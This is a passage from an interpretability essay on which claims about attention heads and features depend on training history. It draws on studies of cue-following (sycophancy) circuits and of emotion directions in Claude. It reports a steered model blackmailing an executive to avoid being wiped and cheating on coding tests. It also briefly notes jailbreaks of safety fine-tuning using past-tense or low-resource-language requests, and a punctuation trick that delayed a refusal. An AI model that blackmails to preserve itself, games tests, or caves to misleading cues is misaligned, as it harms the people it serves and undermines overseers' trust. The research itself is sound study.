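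Researchers can use a family tree of models to decide which ones to compare, although the tree contains no information about components. Li and colleagues' method already measures the change in each weight matrix before averaging the results. If most of a layer changed during fine-tuning and one head in it hardly did, the head's present form dates from before fine-tuning. If the head changed a lot, it might have taken on a new role, or later components might have adapted to it. To find out, researchers would have to run the same ablations on the parent and the child, and they would still know nothing about what happened between the two.

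### Different histories with the same weights

Better methods may recover more from finished weights, but there is a limit that no such method can pass. Suppose a network has a single weight, and the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and 1. The gradient is then the weight minus 1. With a step size of 1, one update takes the weight to 1 from any starting value:

new weight = old weight − 1 × (old weight − 1) = 1

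Someone who finds a weight of 1 can't tell whether it started at 0 or at 3. Smaller step sizes erase the difference more slowly. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After 1,000 updates, the weights that started at 0 and 3 differ by about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and both round to exactly 1 in standard 32-bit floating point.

Real networks keep more of their past than this. Their loss has many low points, so different starting weights usually lead to different final weights, and tests for data order show that even networks with billions of weights retain a faint trace of the order in which training used its examples. The weights can therefore rule out many histories and make others unlikely. But any method that uses only the finished weights must give the same answer for every history that ends in those weights. If a head once had another role in only some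 of these histories, the method can't establish which of them happened.

Further training doesn't remove the limit. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) raises the possibility that the weights and the optimizer state store everything about the past that affects what training does next. This is true for an ordinary training program as long as the state includes the program's random numbers and its place in the data. Two histories that reach the same complete state therefore have the same future, so no later experiment on the model can distinguish them.

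Researchers can still judge which history is more probable. By Bayes' rule, what they learn from the weights changes the odds between two histories as follows:

odds after seeing the weights = odds before × (probability of these weights under the first history / probability under the second)

If two possible training histories were equally likely to produce a model's weights, the weights don't change the odds between them. Rerunning training with different seeds can help set those odds. If a head of a certain kind had an earlier role in eight of nine reruns, the corresponding head in an undocumented model probably did too, though that model might be an exception.

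Researchers can also use evidence from outside the network to distinguish between possible training histories. Suppose that training on either repeated names or repeated variable names in code could have produced the current weights of one of GPT-2 small's Duplicate Token Heads. If OpenAI released the training text and it contained no code, researchers could rule out the history involving code without any checkpoints.

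## Which interpretability claims depend on training history

A missing training record makes some claims about an attention head much less certain and has no effect on others. Head 28 in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, is a good test case because researchers have experimented on it and examined several training stages of a closely related model.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why language models give up correct answers when the prompt contains a cue towards a wrong one. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without such a cue. The cue could be a remark such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, or an example that answered the same question incorrectly. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it. Chat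 models caved to all four kinds of cue, at rates from 4% to 98%.

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues patched one head at a time, replacing its output at the end of the prompt with its output on the same question without the cue. They then patched the eight most effective heads together. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other chat models, this restored the right answer in 69–92% of cases, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. One of Llama's eight is head 28 in layer 18, which they call a reader because the token it attends to most just before the model answers is most often the letter of the cued option.

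### Five claims about one head

The most modest claim is that the head has a certain effect on certain prompts, for example that patching it restores the right answer to some test questions. Defenders of either view of function can accept this claim, because it only describes the result of an experiment on the finished weights and doesn't attribute a function. The claim still needs evidence from an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers often observe an association and then describe it as a cause.

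The head's attention pattern, for example, is only an association. The letter of the cued option also appears in the list of options, and a head may attend to it there because the model is about to choose it. Gupta and colleagues checked this on questions without a cue, using reader heads in two other models. When the model chose a particular wrong letter, these heads attended mainly to that letter in 22–47% of cases, compared with 4% when the model answered correctly.

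A stronger claim is that the head plays the same role across inputs, which is to carry the influence of misleading hints to the answer. On the causal-role view, supporting this claim requires an account of what the head does and tests on varied prompts. Someone who holds the selected-effect view can accept the same evidence as showing what the head does, but not what it is for.

The evidence supports this claim for multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues used three kinds of cue to choose eight heads in Llama. Patching these heads on the fourth kind reversed 81–98% of the caving. When the model wrote its answers freely, patching the circuit reversed only 7% of the caving, while patching random heads reversed up to 5%. In another test, the user challenged the model's correct answers. Patching the circuit reversed 44% of Llama's retractions, but the whole effect came from heads other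 than the readers. These experiments patched groups of heads, so they are indirect evidence about any one head, but it would still be a mistake to call head 28 in layer 18 a "sycophancy head".

The claim that the head will keep its role is a prediction, and neither view of function is enough to support it. If only the prompts are new, the weights stay the same and researchers can test any prompt they think of. But Joshi and colleagues point out that a circuit that accounts for a behaviour in one set of tests can fail on different kinds of input. If developers train the model further, whether the head keeps its role also depends on the new data and settings. A researcher who knows these can train a copy of the model and repeat the patching without any record of the earlier training. Otherwise the best evidence is how similar heads changed in models with public checkpoints.

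The claim that the head exists because it passed on hints is a claim about training history. On the causal-role view, researchers can identify the head's function without knowing whether that claim is true. On the selected-effect view, they need evidence that passing on hints lowered the loss while training was shaping the head. It plausibly did, since earlier statements in a text often help predict what comes next. In the small model Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues multiplied attention to the cue by 0.1. This removed 75% of the caving that wrong cues had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added. Following cues can therefore help a finished model, but the experiment doesn't show that this benefit shaped the heads.

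On the selected-effect view, that history also determines whether the head is malfunctioning when the model follows a wrong hint. The head is working properly if training shaped it to pass on hints from the prompt whether or not they are right, but it is malfunctioning if training shaped it to pass on only reliable ones. On the causal-role view, the head can malfunction only relative to a standard that people supply, such as the developer's wish for correct answers. It is then clearer to say that the model made a mistake and that the head contributed to it.

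The table shows how much researchers can claim with different amounts of the training record.

| Claim about the head | No checkpoints | A few checkpoints | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has this effect on these prompts | Patching can establish it | No need for them | No need for it |
| It plays this role across inputs | Varied experiments can support it | May suggest further experiments | Training data may suggest which inputs to test |
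| It will keep the role on new inputs | Tests on many kinds of input make it more or less likely | Little to add | Training data show which inputs are unfamiliar |
| It will keep the role after further training | Researchers can train a copy and test it, if they know the new data | Show how stable the role has been so far | Reruns can show how often such roles last |
| It is there because it did this | A conjecture from its effects and what is public about the training | Can rule out stages that came after it formed | Can help test which examples strengthened it and why |
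| It is malfunctioning | Only by a standard that people supply | Can show that it stopped doing something | Can support the claim, if the record also supports a selected-effect function |

### A mechanism that post-training tuned

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another chat model, Tulu-3-8B, both come from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had only pretraining. The developers of Tulu-3 published a checkpoint after each of three stages of post-training:

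1. Supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples.
2. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.
3. Reinforcement learning.

The OLMo-2 models have similar checkpoints, so Gupta and colleagues could follow cue-following through two training pipelines.

A common explanation for cue-following is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and post-training teaches models to give such answers. If post-training had built cue-following into the attention heads, replacing a chat model's weights for those heads with the base model's should change how often it follows the cue. Gupta and colleagues copied two sets of these weights, which help determine where a head attends and what it outputs, from the base model into Tulu-3's fine-tuned checkpoint. The checkpoint then picked the cued option on 81–82% of the prompts, compared with 80% before.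 The copied heads still received input from the chat model's other layers, so the result shows only that the difference between the two models doesn't lie in these weights.

The base models' behaviour also suggests that the mechanism came from pretraining. In chat format, four of the six base models hardly ever answer correctly, so they have few correct answers to give up. In this format, post-training seems to have increased caving in four models. But base models can read questions as plain text, and when Gupta and colleagues tested the base and post-trained models that way, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

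Gupta and colleagues got a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, to cave in chat format by fine-tuning it on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. The tuned model picked the cued option at least as often as Tulu-3's fine-tuned checkpoint. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had about the same effect. Patching the eight heads from Meta's chat model reversed 54–73% of the caving in the models tuned on assistant examples, so these models seem to use largely the same mechanism. Cue-following in chat format can therefore be a side effect of teaching a model to act as an assistant. The comparison with Tulu-3 is imperfect because the briefly tuned models answered only about half of the questions correctly without a cue, while the Tulu-3 checkpoint answered 73%.

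The reinforcement learning stage then made cues more influential. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a cue raised the probability of the wrong option more after this stage than before it. The change was usually small. With the four original kinds of cue, it was about 5 percentage points in Tulu-3-8B. To find out where it came from, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the reader heads. They measured the result as follows:

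share of the difference moved = (cue effect after the swap − cue effect before) / (other checkpoint's cue effect − cue effect before)

Suppose a cue raises the probability of the wrong option by 20 points at one checkpoint and 30 at the other. If the swap changes the 20 to 27, it has moved 0.7 of the difference. For suggested answers, the share was 0.61 to 0.73 across both pipelines and both directions. Swapping random sets of layers sometimes had a similar effect in Tulu-3, apparently because those sets included a layer with another important head from the circuit. With such layers excluded, every random swap moved less than 0.3 of the difference. Each pipeline's swap test used fewer than 60 questions, so the exact shares are uncertain.

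A researcher with only the final Tulu-3 model could have found the same heads by patching, with equally good evidence of what they do now. The likely mistake would have been to attribute the heads' origin to preference training. Testing the base model in chat format would have seemed to confirm this, because an extra checkpoint can mislead when the comparison is unfair. A developer who accepted this explanation might remove examples of agreement from the preference data and find that the next model still caved.

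The researcher would also have missed where the last stage changed the model most. In Tulu-3, scaling attention at the reader heads alone didn't move the cue effect towards the other checkpoint's level. So training doesn't always strengthen a behaviour by changing the heads that carry it in the finished model.

Gupta and colleagues' results are evidence that the mechanism existed before post-training, but they don't show why pretraining produced it. Investigating that would require pretraining checkpoints and data, which are public for OLMo-2.

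### A claim about emotions in Claude

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so outsiders have neither its weights nor its training record. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, its developer, looked for directions in its activation space that represent emotions (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had the model write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activations.

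In one test, the model acts as an email assistant and reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. When the researchers steered it towards "desperate", it blackmailed him in 72% of trials. When they steered it away from "desperate" or towards "calm", it never did. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, changing the steering from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%.

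Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that emotion representations are "not merely an incidental by-product of language modeling" and that they help determine how the model behaves. The second claim needs only the causal-role sense of function. The steering experiments support it by showing that the directions affect what the model does, though other descriptions of what the directions represent might fit the same results.

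The first half of the claim is ambiguous, because a by-product of training can still strongly affect a model's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model learned to represent characters' emotions in pretraining because this helps it predict what people will write. If so, helping to predict text could be the selected-effect function of these representations, and their effect on blackmail would be a by-product. The steering experiments don't test this possibility. The researchers probably meant that the representations aren't idle, in which case the whole claim is about causal roles.

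Sofroniew and colleagues also had some evidence about training history, because they could compare the model with its base version. Emotion activations were similar in both, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. This similarity suggests that the representations come mostly from pretraining, if each direction means the same in both versions, as the researchers assumed. Post-training made directions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The researchers suggest that it may also have adapted the representations to guide the assistant's actions. Comparing two checkpoints can show that activations shifted, but not that training reinforced the shift because of its effect on those actions.

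Someone who wants to use steering to make the finished model less likely to cheat needs only the causal-role claim. A developer who wants to know whether different training data would prevent cheating in the next model also needs the historical claim.

Other claims about closed models are worded more clearly. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) states in its subtitle that a "misaligned persona" feature "controls" emergent misalignment, in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. "Controls" describes a causal role, so experiments on the model after that training can support or refute the claim.

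Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that certain circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku "are designed to prevent the model from hallucinating" (making up answers). Nobody designed these circuits directly, so the phrase presumably means that fine-tuning produced them for this purpose. According to the researchers, features that make the model say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them.

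This matters when the circuit goes wrong. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he hadn't written. Some of the familiarity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The experiments don't settle whether these features malfunctioned. They did if fine-tuning shaped them to indicate that the model knows the answer. But if it shaped them to indicate that a name is familiar, they worked properly, and the fault lay in how the rest of the circuit used them.

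### Whether to study training or the finished model

Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI must study training. Their best reason is that a description of a finished model applies to one set of weights, whereas an account of how training produces a behaviour could apply to every model trained that way. Such an account could also help developers predict a problem, correct it during training and eventually design training that avoids it.

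Without such an account, developers have to patch each model afterwards. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This left the model's underlying bias in place. Safety fine-tuning can also be brittle. Researchers have bypassed it by writing requests in the past tense or in languages with little training data.

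There is some evidence that studying training can deliver the predictions Biderman and colleagues want. Developers can forecast a model's final loss fairly accurately from its size and planned computing power. Partly trained checkpoints are also better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a finished model will memorise. But predicting exactly which texts a large model will memorise is still an open problem. Biderman and colleagues also say that no current training method can make an image generator show women in a given profession at a chosen rate.

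Studying training can also lead directly to a repair. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared public checkpoints of OLMo 2 models from before and after DPO to investigate a harmful behaviour that appeared during that stage. The team then ranked the training examples, either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. An outsider couldn't do this with a closed model.

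Other researchers start from the finished model. Sharkey and colleagues list goals such as monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their mechanisms and predicting how they will act in new situations. The best reason to start from the finished model is that people use it. Someone who has to decide whether a model is safe often has no training record, and even with a complete one they would still need to check what the weights do now.

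Lindsey and colleagues made a successful prediction about a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to answer a dangerous request before it refused. Their analysis suggested that starting a new sentence helped trigger the refusal, so they predicted that telling the model not to use punctuation would delay it. This instruction did make the trick somewhat more effective. They didn't need to know how training had produced the mechanism. However, their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

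Repairs to a finished model can also work, as when steering stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from blackmailing anyone in the test. But a repair can remove something useful, as reducing attention to cues did in Gemma-2-2b. Some researchers now judge interpretability methods mainly by measurable results rather than by whether they explain a model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues call this pragmatic interpretability and respond that researchers still need to know when success on a test will carry over to other conditions.

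To oversee a model that is already in use, researchers should study the finished model first, because a training record can't replace tests of its current behaviour. Biderman and colleagues have the stronger case when the aim is to prevent a problem in future models. The cue-following results show why developers need both kinds of research. On the same questions, cues raised the probability of the wrong option by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's chat model than in the final Tulu-3 model, although both came from the same base model. Researchers had to measure how strongly each model followed cues, because they couldn't have predicted it from knowing that the heads came from pretraining. To find out which difference in post-training was responsible, they would have to vary the differences one at a time and retrain the models.
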